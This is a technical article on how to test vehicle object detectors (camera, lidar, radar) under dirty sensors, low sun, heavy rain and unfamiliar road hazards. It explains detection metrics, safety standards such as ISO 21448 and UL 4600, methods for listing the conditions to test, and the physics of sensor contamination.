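# Testing Object Detectors with Dirty Sensors, Glare, Heavy Rain and Damaged or Unfamiliar Surroundings

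## What a detector test measures and where bad conditions enter

An object detector is software that reports which objects are in a sensor's data and where they are, usually as boxes with a class ("pedestrian", "lorry") and a confidence score. Cars with automatic emergency braking use detectors, as do robotaxis, some farm machines and some drones. Developers mostly train and rank detectors on recordings from ordinary driving. A detector that ranks high on these recordings may still miss a pedestrian when mud covers part of the lens, when the sun is low behind her, when rain is heavy, or when she is standing beside wreckage that resembles nothing in the training data. Tests under such conditions measure how often such misses happen and how bad the condition has to get before they do.

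Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein (2021), in *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving*, divide any test into a criterion, a metric, a scenario and a reference. For pedestrians in rain, the criterion might be that the detector misses at most one in a hundred at 40 metres. The metric is the share missed, the scenario fixes the rain, the light and the pedestrian's path, and the reference is independent knowledge of her true position. In bad conditions, the reference is often the weak part. If people draw the reference boxes on the same rain-blurred images that the detector gets, a pedestrian whom nobody can make out isn't counted, so the score omits the worst misses. Her true position has to come from another source, such as a satellite positioning receiver that she carries.

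### From the light source to the tracker

In a camera system, light from the sun or a headlamp reflects off a pedestrian and travels through the air, the sensor cover (a windscreen or the window of a housing) and a lens to a chip, which turns it into pixels. The detector turns the pixels into boxes, and a tracker joins the boxes from successive frames into one path per object. Each bad condition acts at one or more of these stages.

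| Link | Conditions that act there | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Light source | Low sun, oncoming headlights, night | Too much light from one direction, or too little overall |
| Air | Heavy rain, spray, fog | Drops scatter and absorb light; contrast and range fall |
| Object and surroundings | Wet road, parked cars, damaged or unfamiliar structures | Reflections appear, part of the object is out of view, or the scene differs from the training data |
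| Sensor cover | Mud, salt, ice, insects, scratches, raindrops | The cover blocks, blurs or scatters light |
| Sensor | Glare, darkness | Pixels reach their maximum value, or noise swamps the signal |
| Detector | Anything above, and unfamiliar objects | A miss, a false detection or a wrong class |
| Tracker | Misses over many frames in a row | The path breaks off or starts too late |

Most conditions appear in more than one row. Low sun is a fault of the source, but it also lights up specks on the cover and overloads the chip. *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving* (2023) sets out such links for lidar as a causal network, in which weather changes the road surface and the illumination, these change the reflections in the scene, and the reflections change how many objects the system misses. Spraying water on a lens in a laboratory therefore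 tests wet covers but cannot stand in for heavy rain, because it leaves out the drops in the air and the mirror-like road.

*Systematic Categorization of Influencing Factors on Radar-Based Perception* (2021) describes tracking in two steps. The tracker predicts where each known object should be next, then matches new measurements to those predictions. This lets it bridge a single missed frame, but it can't make up for a missed detection of a pedestrian who steps out of the glare and has never been tracked. Scores therefore differ before and after tracking, and a test report has to state which it gives.

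### How cameras, lidar and radar measure

A camera records incoming light, so it needs the sun or lamps. It captures colour, texture and shape, and *From Model-Based to Data-Driven Simulation* (2023) rates it as providing the most semantic information of the three sensors. A single camera doesn't measure distance directly, so distance has to be inferred from its images.

Lidar sends out laser pulses and times the echoes. Distance is the speed of light times the delay, divided by two, so the echo from an object 50 metres away arrives after a third of a microsecond. Many pulses in many directions give a three-dimensional cloud of points, by day or night. *Survey on LiDAR Perception in Adverse Weather Conditions* (Dreissig, Scheuble and colleagues, 2023) attributes the changes in lidar performance in fog, snow and rain to scattered light and occlusion. A dirty cover also reduces a lidar's light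 more than a camera's, because the pulse crosses the film on the way out and again on the way back. With a film that passes 70 per cent of the light, a camera loses 30 per cent and a lidar loses 51 per cent.

Radar does the same with radio waves, and also measures an object's relative speed from the shift in the echo's frequency. A typical car radar's waves are about 4 millimetres long, while lidar's are less than two thousandths of a millimetre. Fog droplets are around a hundredth of a millimetre across, so they disturb lidar badly but hardly affect radar. Raindrops grow to millimetres, so heavy rain does affect radar. Radar's points are also sparser and more random than lidar's, so engineers mostly use it to support the other two sensors.

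Bad weather can affect all three sensors. In *Safe Autonomous Driving in Adverse Weather*, Sezgin, Vriesman and colleagues (2023) recorded a moving test vehicle with all three, by day and at night, in a facility where they could set and repeat rain and fog. They treat radar, too, as a sensor that needs monitoring for weather, so a claim that radar will cope with rain also needs testing.

### Scoring a detector, and what the average hides

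To score a detector, the tester has to decide when a reported box matches a real object. The usual measure is intersection over union (IoU), which is the area shared by the reported box and the true box divided by the total area they cover. Suppose a pedestrian's true box is 40 pixels wide and 100 high. A reported box of the same size, 10 pixels too far left, shares 3,000 pixels with it, and together they cover 5,000, so the IoU is 0.6. At 15 pixels the IoU is 0.45. With the common threshold of 0.5, those extra 5 pixels turn a correct detection into two errors, a missed pedestrian and a false detection, although a car would brake for either box. *Continual Object Detection* (2022) gives 0.5 as the common value and notes that some benchmarks average over thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95. Hoss and colleagues point out that others ignore overlap and accept any detection whose centre lies within a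 set distance of the true one, such as two metres.

The other dial is the confidence threshold, below which the system ignores a detection. Raising it removes false detections and adds misses. At any one setting:

- Miss rate is the number of missed objects divided by the number of objects present. Its complement, the share found, is called recall.
- Precision is the number of correct detections divided by all detections. It falls as false detections increase.

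Average precision (AP) does not depend on a single confidence threshold. *A novel method for object detection using deep learning and CAD models* (2021) describes varying the threshold from 0 to 1 and plotting precision against recall. AP is the area under that curve, here on a scale from 0 to 100. Most papers rank detectors by mAP, the mean AP over all classes.

Suppose that a test set holds 100 pedestrians, 90 in even daylight and 10 against a low sun. Detector A finds 88 of the 90 and 2 of the 10, with no false detections. Its precision stays perfect up to a recall of 0.90, so its AP is 90, even though it misses 2 per cent of the pedestrians in daylight and 80 per cent of those against the sun. If its two detections against the sun have a confidence of 0.3 and the car acts only on detections of 0.5 or above, the car misses all ten. The AP is still 90, because it is calculated over all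 confidence thresholds.

Detector B finds 81 of the 90 and 8 of the 10. Its AP is 89, so it ranks below A. But B misses fewer people than A once more than about 11.5 per cent of the pedestrians the car meets stand against a low sun. A buyer cannot see this from either AP. Ten pedestrians are also far too few to settle the comparison, since eight misses out of ten are compatible with a true miss rate anywhere from about 44 to 97 per cent. Averaging over classes makes the problem even harder to see, because with ten classes a 30-point fall in pedestrian AP lowers the mAP by only 3 points.

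Pettersen and Zhu (2026), in *Robustness of Object Detection of Autonomous Vehicles in Adverse Weather Conditions*, make the same criticism of mAP and propose a different measure. They took 100 images, added synthetic fog, rain, snow, shadow, sun flare, brightening or darkening in steps of 2.5 per cent, and recorded the strength at which a detector's output first changed. Averaged over all seven effects, this was 71.9 per cent of full strength for Faster R-CNN, an older design that favours accuracy over speed, and between 39.6 and 43.5 per cent for the other three detectors. In the fast YOLO family, the newer YOLOv11s averaged half a percentage point higher than YOLOv5s but did worse in snow and shadow.

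This measure is more informative than mAP on clean images, but it is still an average and needs the same suspicion. On average, YOLOv11s first failed at 90.5 per cent intensity in darkening and 15.1 per cent in snow. Pettersen and Zhu expect Faster R-CNN to fail in fog above its average of 70 per cent, but with a standard deviation of 18 points, many images must have failed well below that. The percentages are also settings in an image-editing library and are not tied to visibility in metres. Pettersen and Zhu define failure as a departure from the detector's own output on the clean image, so a pedestrian it already misses there does not count as a failure.

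A more serious problem is that all these scores ignore the consequences of an error. Missing an object 10 metres ahead in the car's path counts the same as missing one 80 metres away on the far pavement. Hoss and colleagues find that almost no benchmark metric takes safety into account. The one exception they know of compares what a route planner would do given the detector's output with what it would do given the true objects. On a public benchmark, this metric would have ranked the entries quite differently from mAP. A simpler remedy is to report the reliable detection range, which is the greatest distance at which the detector finds an object with a stated probability. An engineer can compare that range with the car's stopping distance.

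### Lost, altered or unfamiliar

Misses that look alike in the score can have quite different causes, and these call for different tests.

Sometimes the sensor data contains no trace of a pedestrian. Mud may cover her part of the lens, a van may stand in front of her, or the sun may drive the pixels around her to the same maximum value. Retraining the detector cannot recover the missing information. Its miss rate on the blocked area will be close to 100 per cent, so there is no point in measuring it. It is more useful to measure how much of the view can be lost before the vehicle is unsafe, whether another sensor covers the gap, and whether the system detects the loss.

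Rain streaks, a thin film of dirt or dim light leave a person visible in the data, but with weaker contrast and blurred edges. Two detectors can give different answers on the same degraded frame, so the quality of the software matters. To measure the effect, a tester worsens the condition in steps, each tied to a physical quantity such as millimetres of rain per hour, keeps everything else the same, and plots miss rate or detection range against severity. Training on such data can help. Pettersen and Zhu found that training on images with simulated weather improved robustness, though with diminishing returns and a decline when they overdid it.

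A detector can also receive a clear signal from an unusual scene, such as an overturned tanker at noon or a bridge with half its railing missing. Unusual content has no severity level for a tester to increase, and a thousand frames of one tanker only show how the detector handles that tanker, so the test needs many different kinds of object and scene. The tester also can't simply check the detector against a specification. As Hoss and colleagues report from earlier work, nobody can write complete rules for what a pedestrian is, so developers specify the concept through examples in the training set, and whatever the examples leave out is unspecified.

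A tester can roughly classify a miss by first showing the raw camera recording to a person. If the person cannot find the pedestrian even when someone points to the place, the signal is lost. If the person can, the tester repeats the scene without the rain or dirt. If the detection returns, the signal was altered. If the miss persists in clear conditions, the tester puts a familiar object in the same spot to check whether unfamiliarity is the cause. The method is imperfect because people read lidar and radar data poorly, and a condition can change category as it worsens, as when a film of mud dries into a crust.

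### Operational design domain, triggering condition and broken component

For road vehicles, the relevant standard is ISO 21448, on the "safety of the intended functionality" (International Organization for Standardization [ISO], 2022). It defines the operational design domain (ODD) as the "specific conditions under which a given driving automation system is designed to function". According to a note, "designed" here means "specified". The conditions may concern place, time, weather or the vehicle itself, such as its speed. The ODD is thus a written commitment, for instance "motorways, by day, no heavy rain", and the test has to establish whether the detector copes within it.

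A triggering condition is a specific condition of a scenario that sets off a system reaction that contributes to hazardous behaviour. In ISO's example, an emergency braking system mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes on the motorway. The system's weakness is its inaccurate perception, and the triggering condition is the circumstance that led to the mistake. Several conditions, such as a wet road and a setting sun, may also gradually combine to have this effect. ISO calls a condition a *potential* triggering condition until someone establishes that it has this effect. The conditions on a tester's list therefore start out as potential ones, however the tester chose them.

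The weakness can be in the detector's performance or in its specification. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023), a paper on error models for driving automation, gives a detector that finds too few obstacles as an example of insufficient performance. If the specified detection range is too short for the ODD, the weakness is in the specification, and the detector may pass every test against that range while the car may still hit someone.

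Nothing has broken in either case. A dead camera chip, a loose cable or a software bug falls under a separate standard, ISO 26262, which covers functional safety. Age and dirt make the distinction less clear. NHTSA, the US road safety agency, sponsored a project on sensor degradation, the gradual decline of a sensor's output from its normal level. A scratched cover, for example, gets worse for years without failing on any particular day. Assigning such cases explicitly to one of the two analyses is safest, because otherwise each team may assume that the other is handling them.

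Putze, Westhofen and colleagues (2023) show in *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* that the definition of "triggering condition" is circular. It depends on "hazardous behaviour", which ISO never defines and which the standard's diagrams explain in terms of triggering conditions. The paper instead defines a hazard as a potential source of harm, and hazardous behaviour as behaviour, including a failure to act, that can lead to a hazard. In one example, an automated car behind a lorry has only a limited ability to observe the plates of ice on the lorry's roof, and the hazardous behaviour is the car's failure to adjust its distance. A tester therefore has to decide beforehand which misses are hazardous. The paper also defines the *occurrence* of a triggering condition as the probability of encountering it in operation, and the choice between detectors A and B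 above depends on that probability as much as on the miss rates.

Low sun will usually lie inside the operational design domain (ODD) of a car that drives by day. Heavy rain may lie outside it but still belongs in the test. Koopman and Widen (2024) argue in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* that without a human driver, the system itself has to stay within its ODD and needs an acceptably safe response when a sudden change takes it outside. The US investigation into Tesla crashes in low visibility concerns much the same ability. On railways, according to *Towards Virtual Testing of Perception in the Railway Domain*, engineers can model the operating domain of a closed metro comprehensively, but full coverage is out of reach on open lines, where the train has to detect that it has left its domain and then halt or hand over control.

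## Drawing up the list of conditions to test

Nobody can prove that a list of bad conditions is complete. Koopman and Fratrik (2019) concede this about their own list for autonomous vehicles in *How Many Operational Design Domains, Objects, and Events*, and offer it as a starting point. But testers can show how they chose each condition and explain why they removed any others.

Driving until no new problems turn up is a poor substitute for a list of conditions. The Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association's *Automated Driving Safety Evaluation Framework* (2026) cites estimates that a developer would have to drive about 11 billion miles to demonstrate safety with 95 per cent confidence, and would have to start again after changing the system. Even that distance would not guarantee that the vehicle had encountered every relevant factor. Published recordings are not enough either, because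 they consist mostly of images and trajectories and often contain no information on why perception went wrong.

The tester has to derive the list, and can start from the physics of the sensors, structured questions about what might deviate from normal, the hardware, or reports of what has already happened. The example used here is an invented driverless delivery van that works in city streets at up to 50 km/h, by day and night. It has a camera behind the windscreen, a lidar on the roof and a radar in the front bumper.

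### Starting from the physics of each sensor

The Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association begins with the observation that combinations of weather and traffic are effectively infinite, whereas the ways in which physics can interfere with driving are not. Driving consists of perceiving, deciding and operating the vehicle, and the association assigns one type of disturbance to each:

- A perception disturbance keeps the sensors from perceiving the surroundings correctly. Mud on a lens is an example.
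- A traffic disturbance is a dangerous arrangement of road and road users, such as a car cutting in.
- A vehicle-dynamics disturbance, such as a crosswind or a slippery road, makes the vehicle hard to control.

"Rain" is too vague an entry under this scheme because it covers two disturbances that need different tests. Rain weakens the lidar's signal, which is a perception disturbance, and reduces tyre grip, which is a vehicle-dynamics disturbance.

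To find the perception disturbances, the association crosses two lists. One list groups causes by where they occur, which can be in the vehicle and its sensors, the surroundings, or the object the system has to perceive. Each group is subdivided until it reaches something a tester could set up. For the front surface of a radar, for instance, the entries include water, ice, snow, dry and wet clay, car-wash wax, insects and bird droppings, most of them both as an even layer and as spots.

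The other list gives the ways a measurement can go wrong. It separates the target signal (S), which comes from the object, from noise (N) and undesired signals (U), which come from something else. For lidar, S may be too strong, too weak, blocked or deflected, and an echo from a raindrop is a U. Detection depends largely on the ratio of S to N. If a film of dirt halves the signal and sunlight doubles the noise, the ratio falls to a quarter, whereas either change alone would only halve it. For cameras, the association follows the light through the optics, the image chip and the image processing, and then the data through the recognition software.

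The result is a matrix for each sensor, with causes in the rows and mechanisms in the columns. The cells show whether each effect is small, medium or great. In the radar matrix, the row for the sun is empty and dense fog has one small effect, while heavy rain has medium effects through three mechanisms. In the lidar matrix, both the sun and fog have great effects. A tester for the van can fill in the "sensors affected" column of the finished list almost directly from these matrices.

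Testers can also use the matrices to shorten the list. Causes in the same column act through the same mechanism, so the association treats them as interchangeable. The tester picks one whose range is at least as severe as anything expected in the ODD, preferably one that a test facility can reproduce. The radar matrix alone has more than a hundred rows, but the association's detailed scenarios use just eleven models, five for radar and three each for lidar and cameras. For example, one camera model covers overexposure, and one lidar model covers reflections from raindrops.

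If the system under test includes a trained detector, tests with water may not show how it performs with mud, even when both cause the same loss of lidar light. The two may leave different patterns in the data, and the training set may have contained plenty of rain and no mud, so the miss rates may differ. Before dropping mud in favour of water, a tester should compare the two on a small sample at the same loss of light.

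The association sets the range of each condition from legal limits where they exist and from statistics where they don't. Its example of a legal limit is the closure of roads when visibility falls below 50 metres. A fog test could stop there, but that is only safe if someone actually closes the road in time. The ranges for rainfall, brightness and the height of the sun come from environmental records.

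The association compared its traffic scenarios with Japanese accident records and found that they covered 99.89 per cent of the accident scenes. These scenes were collisions between vehicles, sorted by road layout and manoeuvre, so the figure does not measure whether the list of perception disturbances is complete. Accident records would be a poor way to check this, since they rarely show what a sensor received. In German motorway data, about a tenth of the accidents fell outside the traffic scenarios, and some of these involved obstacles or animals on the road.

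Physics also gives little help in listing unfamiliar objects, because no physical principle determines which objects a training set lacks. The camera matrix does have a column for objects "not in learning data", and its rows for fallen objects mention cardboard boxes, tyres, blue tarpaulins and carpets.

### Asking what could be more, less or missing

*CV-HAZOP* (Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues, 2015) borrows a method from the chemical industry called hazard and operability analysis (HAZOP). Experts divide a plant into parts, list the parameters of each part, and apply a fixed set of guide words to every parameter to prompt ideas they would not otherwise have had. For example, when they apply "more" to the pressure in a pipe, they ask what would raise the pressure and what would happen as a result.

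Zendel and colleagues divided computer vision into seven parts: light sources, the medium the light crosses, single objects, several objects together, the observer's optics, the observer's electronics, and the algorithm. These parts have 52 parameters in total. Those for the medium, for example, are transparency, spectrum, texture, wave properties and particles. The 17 guide words include the standard "no", "more", "less", "as well as", "part of", "reverse" and "other than", plus additions for space and time, such as "close", "behind", "late" and "faster". Pairing each parameter with each guide word gives 884 combinations. At least three of the researchers worked through each part, and the work took a year. Some combinations had no sensible meaning and others had several, and the final list had 947 entries.

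One entry applies "more" to the intensity of a light source, meaning that the source shines more strongly than expected. The consequence is too much light in the scene, and the hazard is overexposure of the objects it lights. The procedure then has three steps, shown here for the van.

1. Check whether the situation can arise. It can, for example under a low sun.
2. Check whether the hazard applies to the system. It applies to the camera, though not to the radar.
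3. Make the entry specific. The sun is low *behind* the van and shines on a pedestrian in a white coat who is standing in front of a white wall. The dark road fills most of the picture, so the camera chooses a long exposure. Coat and wall both reach the maximum pixel value, and her outline disappears.

Anyone writing a list from memory would put the sun in front of the van, where it dazzles drivers. That case falls under a different guide word, "where else", which covers light reaching the sensor from an unexpected direction. The tester now has a scene to build but still needs a severity and a frequency, which HAZOP does not provide. Severity could be measured here as the share of the pedestrian's pixels at the maximum value.

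Zendel and colleagues also used the list to examine existing test data for stereo vision, which calculates distance from the differences between two camera images. Six experts judged 552 entries irrelevant to this task and could not decide 106 from the images alone, which left 289. They then searched three well-known datasets for these hazards. The road dataset, KITTI, contained the most, 76 (about 26 per cent), and the two indoor datasets contained 57 and 34. All three mostly lacked effects of the medium, the sensor and several light sources acting together, which are a large part of testing in bad conditions.

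The group then outlined the hazardous areas in the images and ran six stereo algorithms. In all 18 combinations of algorithm and dataset, the share of wrong pixels was 1.05 to 2.23 times as high inside the outlines as over the whole image. Boxes of the same size in random positions gave roughly the same error as the whole image, so the size of the areas does not explain the result.

This is decent evidence that experts using guide words can find places where vision algorithms struggle. The evidence is weaker for KITTI than for the indoor sets because KITTI's reference distances came from a lidar, which has trouble with reflections and very dark surfaces, and they covered only 37 per cent of the pixels inside the outlines. The algorithms also estimated distance by fixed rules and were not designed to recognise pedestrians. They fail on a textureless wall because it has nothing to match between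 the two images, but the same wall might make a pedestrian in front of it easier for a trained detector to find, so each entry is a hypothesis to test again for the van.

### Going through the hardware

Engineers who want a product to work reliably often draw a parameter diagram. It shows what goes into the product, what should come out, and the "noise factors" that disturb the output and that the designer cannot fully control. Noise here means any such influence, not just noise in the signal. Li and colleagues (2022) drew up such a diagram for car cameras, with thirty factors in five groups, and a grid of test situations from 2025 builds on these factors. The usual five groups, with examples for the van, are:

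- **Variation between units.** One windscreen is slightly more curved than the next, or a camera sits half a degree off.
- **Change over time.** The lens yellows and the cover collects scratches.
- **Use.** A heavy load presses the rear of the van down.
- **Surroundings.** Heat changes the behaviour of the image chip, and rain falls on the windscreen.
- **Neighbouring parts.** The wiper crosses the picture, or a parcel on the dashboard is reflected in the glass.

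These factors can have large effects even when they look trivial. Suppose that, in perfect weather, a load lowers the van's rear axle by about 6 centimetres, tilting the nose up by 1 degree. The camera is 1.5 metres above the road, and the software infers a pedestrian's distance from the point where her feet meet the road. If nothing corrects for the tilt, the software will place a pedestrian who is 40 metres away at about 27 metres. If hard braking tilts the nose down by 1 degree instead, it will place her at about 75 metres. Both estimates count as misses under a matching rule that allows an error of two metres.

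NHTSA took a similar approach in its project on sensor degradation. Researchers at the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute chose the degradations from the literature and from interviews with people in the industry, and used three severity levels. The literature and interviews help narrow the list, because a parameter diagram doesn't show which of its factors occur in real vehicles.

Many hardware factors also appear in the camera matrix of the Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association, including replaced tyres, defective pixels and an overloaded processor in hot conditions. The overlap is reassuring, but going through the hardware still makes the tester consider the particular van being tested. A tester working from a list organised around the weather can easily overlook the possibility that a repair shop will fit a windscreen from another supplier.

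### Using field reports and the prompts in UL 4600

Some conditions get onto a list only because they have surprised someone. *Systematizing the Unusual* (Czarnecki, 2026) mentions automated vehicles that hit unusual debris or drove over fallen power lines or a pressurised hose that emergency services had laid across the road. A physical analysis could have explained afterwards why a thin cable is hard to detect, but it probably would not have led anyone to list a cable lying on the road as a condition to test.

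Czarnecki's method combines guide words with public recordings. The guide words are more colourful than those of HAZOP and include "unsecured", "illegal", "exploding" and "oversize". He applies them to a structured vocabulary of everything on and around a road, so "exploding" and "manhole" give "exploding manhole". He then looks for recordings of the condition from dashcams, phones and fixed cameras. When a recording shows something new, he adds words for it to the vocabulary and repeats the process. His catalogue has more than 300 hazardous conditions and over a thousand recordings. Its entries for manholes include fires, explosions, surges of water and a pedestrian climbing out.

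People upload striking footage, so these recordings contain far more rare events than ordinary research drives do, and a tester cannot use them to estimate how often anything happens. They also underrepresent problems that a camera cannot see, such as a thin film on a lidar cover, which may halve the sensor's range without giving anyone a reason to upload a video.

UL 4600, a US safety standard for autonomous products, offers another way to check the list. Each clause contains a requirement followed by "prompt elements", which are points for the developer to consider. Mobility Engineering Technology's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard* explains that the prompts are there to keep a team from overlooking something, and that the team only has to act on those that matter for its vehicle. UL Standards & Engagement's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* calls the prompt lists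 "non-exhaustive" and says design teams are expected to add items relevant to their product and its ODD, so addressing every prompt doesn't show that the list of test conditions is complete. The same text covers foreseeable misuse and physical attacks, including damage to a sensor, which for the van adds vandalism with a key or paint.

According to UL, the developer has to argue credibly that the system will detect and classify relevant objects. The standard does not prescribe sensors or a test for each condition. Readers can find the prompts in Underwriters Laboratories' *UL 4600 Voting Version December 2019* (2019), a draft released for personal use that is nearly identical to the first edition.

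Philip Koopman was a principal contributor to the standard, according to his *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, and the lists he wrote with Frank Fratrik are similar. For objects, they name farm equipment, construction crews, street festivals, draft animals, spilled cargo and low-flying aircraft. Going through such a list takes an hour and will usually turn up something to add. Its weakness is that a tester may tick off "farm equipment" after a test with one clean tractor in daylight.

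### Putting the routes together

The physics is the best place to start for glare, rain and dirt, because it gives the mechanism, the affected sensors and often a unit of measurement. For the van's ageing, loading and repairs, it is more productive to start from the hardware. Guide words can produce conditions that nobody has met yet, but they also produce long lists and take a great deal of expert time. Field reports help most with damaged and unfamiliar surroundings, where the hard part is thinking of the object at all.

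Two teams working separately can also give a rough estimate of how many conditions are missing. Suppose that one team lists 40 conditions for the van and another lists 35, with 28 in common. If the teams found conditions independently, the first team probably found about 28/35, or 80 per cent, of all the conditions. The total would then be 40/0.8 = 50. Together the teams have 47, so about three are missing. The true number is probably higher, because both teams will list obvious conditions such as heavy rain and overlook the same obscure ones. The estimate can still warn of a very incomplete list. If the two lists have only 10 conditions in common, the estimated total is 140, of which the teams have found 65, so it is too early to start testing.

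Part of the finished list for the van might look like this. The van's ODD covers rain up to 10 millimetres per hour, visibility of at least 200 metres and roads open to traffic. "How often" is in hours per 1,000 hours of driving, unless the cell gives another unit.

| Condition | Mechanism | Sensors affected | Measurable severity | How often | ODD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low sun ahead | Direct light overloads pixels and adds noise | Camera, lidar | Height of the sun and angle from the line of sight, in degrees | 4 | Inside |
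| Low sun behind, pale pedestrian and wall | Both reach the maximum pixel value | Camera | Share of her pixels at the maximum | 1 | Inside |
| Rain up to 10 mm/h | Drops scatter and absorb the signal | All three | Millimetres per hour | 60 | Inside |
| Rain above 10 mm/h | The same, but stronger | All three | Millimetres per hour | 2 | Outside |
| Dense fog | Droplets scatter light | Camera, lidar; radar slightly | Visibility in metres | 5 | Outside |
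| Mud on the sensor cover | Mud blocks or absorbs the signal | All three, radar least | Share of the cover blocked; share of light that passes | 20 | Inside |
| Scratched cover, from wear or vandalism | Scratches scatter light | Camera, lidar | Share of light scattered | 1 van in 10 | Inside |
| Heavy load in the rear | The sensors tilt | All three | Tilt in degrees | 200 | Inside |
| Tarpaulin on the road | Shape may be missing from the training data | Camera, lidar | No scale; count different objects | Unknown | Inside |
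| Fallen power line | Thin object gives little contrast and few echoes | All three | Thickness and distance | Unknown | Outside |

The frequencies are invented, except the one for low sun ahead, which comes from a rough calculation. At Berlin's latitude of about 52 degrees, the sun is between 0 and 10 degrees above the horizon for about two and a half hours a day on average, or 10 per cent of the time. If clouds hide it two-thirds of the time, just over 3 per cent remains. If the sun causes trouble only within 20 degrees on either side of the driving direction, and the van drives equally in all directions, it faces the sun for one-ninth of that time, or about 4 hours in 1,000. The figure will be much higher for a van that leaves the depot eastwards every morning, so the real routes and timetable should replace the assumption that all directions are equally likely.

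A rare condition can cause more misses than a common one, so a low figure is not a reason to delete a row. Suppose that the van meets 10 pedestrians an hour and misses 1 per cent of them in moderate rain and 40 per cent in heavy rain. In 1,000 hours, it will miss 6 people in the 60 hours of moderate rain and 8 in the 2 hours of heavy rain. Rare conditions may also lie inside the ODD. Koopman and Fratrik distinguish elements that are rare but in scope, such as toll booths and police stops, from those outside it. They also ask for special attention to the limits of the equipment, such as the minimum light a camera needs.

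The severity column takes the most work, but existing standards help in places. *Road vehicles* (ISO 24650, 2024), a standard on sensor cleaning, separates dust and mud, frost and snow, and mist and rain, and uses photographs to assess the sensor's front surface. A tester can borrow the categories and the photographic method for the mud row. The standard does not cover insects or continuous rain. It also does not measure detection, so it gives no level of dirt at which a detector should still work. For dust in a warehouse or factory, ASTM (2019) describes air quality by the size and density of the particles. Where no scale exists, as with the tarpaulin, it is better to leave the cell without one than to invent a "severity 3".

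### Testing beyond the edge of the ODD

The conditions in three rows of the table lie outside the van's ODD, but by Koopman and Widen's argument they still belong in the test. The Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association requires an automated driving system to detect the edge of its ODD and fall back. Both steps take time, and the detector has to keep finding pedestrians until the van has stopped.

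How far the tests must go beyond the declared rain limit depends on the van's design. Suppose the limit is 10 millimetres per hour and the van's rain sensor reads 20 per cent too low, so that it shows 10 when the true figure is 12.5. The van needs 30 seconds to confirm the reading and another 60 to find a safe place to stop. In a cloudburst that grows by 5 millimetres per hour every minute, the rain reaches 20 millimetres per hour in those 90 seconds, while the van covers 1,250 metres at 50 km/h. The detector therefore needs testing in rain of up to 20 millimetres per hour, twice the declared limit, unless the van slows down early enough for a shorter detection range to be sufficient.

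Tests should cover conditions just inside and just outside the limits the van is designed for. Tests just inside the limits show whether the detector still works and whether the van stops needlessly. Tests just outside show whether the van detects that it has crossed a limit, how long that takes, and how many pedestrians it misses in the meantime. Some tests should also start with the van outside the limits, because it may already be foggy when the van leaves the depot.

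Without these tests, a developer could improve the results by shrinking the ODD. If the detector fails in rain above 7 millimetres per hour, lowering the limit from 10 to 7 removes the failed test. Lowering the limit can be the right decision, and for vehicle control the association tells manufacturers to declare conditions that the vehicle cannot handle as ODD boundaries. But the new limit is useful only if the van can recognise on the road when the rain exceeds it.

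The association excludes flooding and disaster-level storms from its evaluation of vehicle control, which is reasonable because no one expects a delivery van to steer through deep water. But the van has to detect the water to stay out of it. Czarnecki counts flooded roads and collapsed bridges among the situations in which the response of current systems is uncertain. Both therefore stay on the list for the detector, and the test measures the distance at which the van recognises them.

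## Dirty, scratched and blocked sensors

*Surround-View Cameras based Holistic Visual Perception for Automated Driving* (2022) points out that rain changes from frame to frame, whereas mud and drops on a lens mostly stay still and can be removed by a cleaning system. If mud covers the part of the lens that faces the pavement, the camera may miss every pedestrian who steps into the road until the lens is cleaned.

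Most of the dirt comes from the road. *Let's Get Dirty* (2019) lists mud and water thrown up by tyres, wind-blown dust, and detergent foam. The foam means that a cleaning system can also contaminate a lens.

### Why a clear film can be worse than a black spot

A speck on a camera's cover slightly darkens a blurred patch of the picture, because it is too close to be in focus and light from each point of the scene enters through the whole opening of the lens. If the opening of the van's camera is 3 mm wide and the windscreen is 50 mm in front of it, a dead fly 1 mm across blocks at most a ninth of the light from any point, so a pedestrian behind it looks up to about 11 per cent darker. To hide her completely at 40 metres, a blob of mud has to be about 5 mm high, 3 mm for the opening and 2 mm for the angle her height takes up.

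Cameras on the outside of a vehicle are more vulnerable. *WoodScape* (2019), a dataset from "surround-view" cameras, which cover all sides of a car, notes that these are usually exposed directly to dirt, unlike a front camera behind the windscreen. Their lenses may have openings of less than 1 mm, small enough for the same fly to block all the light from part of the scene.

A film over the whole cover affects the light from every point, and the harm depends on whether it absorbs the light or scatters it. Suppose a pedestrian's coat has a brightness of 40 and the wall behind her 60. The contrast, which is the difference divided by the sum, is 20/100, or 0.2. A film that absorbs a fifth of the light lowers the values to 32 and 48 but leaves the contrast at 0.2, and the camera can compensate with a longer exposure. A dried film of salt that scatters the same fifth also spreads light from the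 sky over the picture. If this adds 40 to every pixel, the values become 72 and 88 and the contrast falls to 0.1.

Clear material also bends light if its thickness varies. A water drop acts as a small extra lens, and *Let's Get Dirty* shows that one large drop can strongly affect object detection. *WoodScape* sorts dirt into opaque (mud, dust) and transparent (water, ice) types, but notes that water often makes parts of the image look opaque.

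### Weak echoes and bent beams

A dirty film also reduces a lidar's range, because each pulse crosses the film twice. The echo from a surface larger than the beam weakens with the square of the distance, so a film that halves the echo cuts the range to about 70 per cent of its clean value. A lidar that could detect a pedestrian up to 60 metres away when clean can then do so only up to about 42 metres. The film also reflects some of each pulse straight back, which produces stray returns very close to the sensor.

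Radar waves pass through a thin layer of dry dust with little loss, but water absorbs them, so wet mud, melting snow and a soaked bumper are worse for radar than the same materials when dry. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a classification of sensor faults, also lists condensation, which blurs cameras and detunes radars.

A layer of uneven thickness bends the radar beam as a prism bends light. If the filler in a bumper repair has a refractive index of 1.7 and gets 1 mm thicker over a width of 20 mm, the beam turns by about 2 degrees. A car 60 metres ahead then appears 2 metres to one side of its true position, possibly in the wrong lane.

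| Contamination or damage | Camera | Lidar | Radar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mud | Blocks part of the view | Blocks or weakens echoes | Absorbs when wet |
| Dust | Dims and lowers contrast | Weakens echoes, adds stray returns | Little effect when dry |
| Salt film | Scatters light over the whole picture | Weakens and distorts echoes | Little effect when dry |
| Standing drops | Blur and distort | Bend or scatter pulses | Absorb where they join into a layer |
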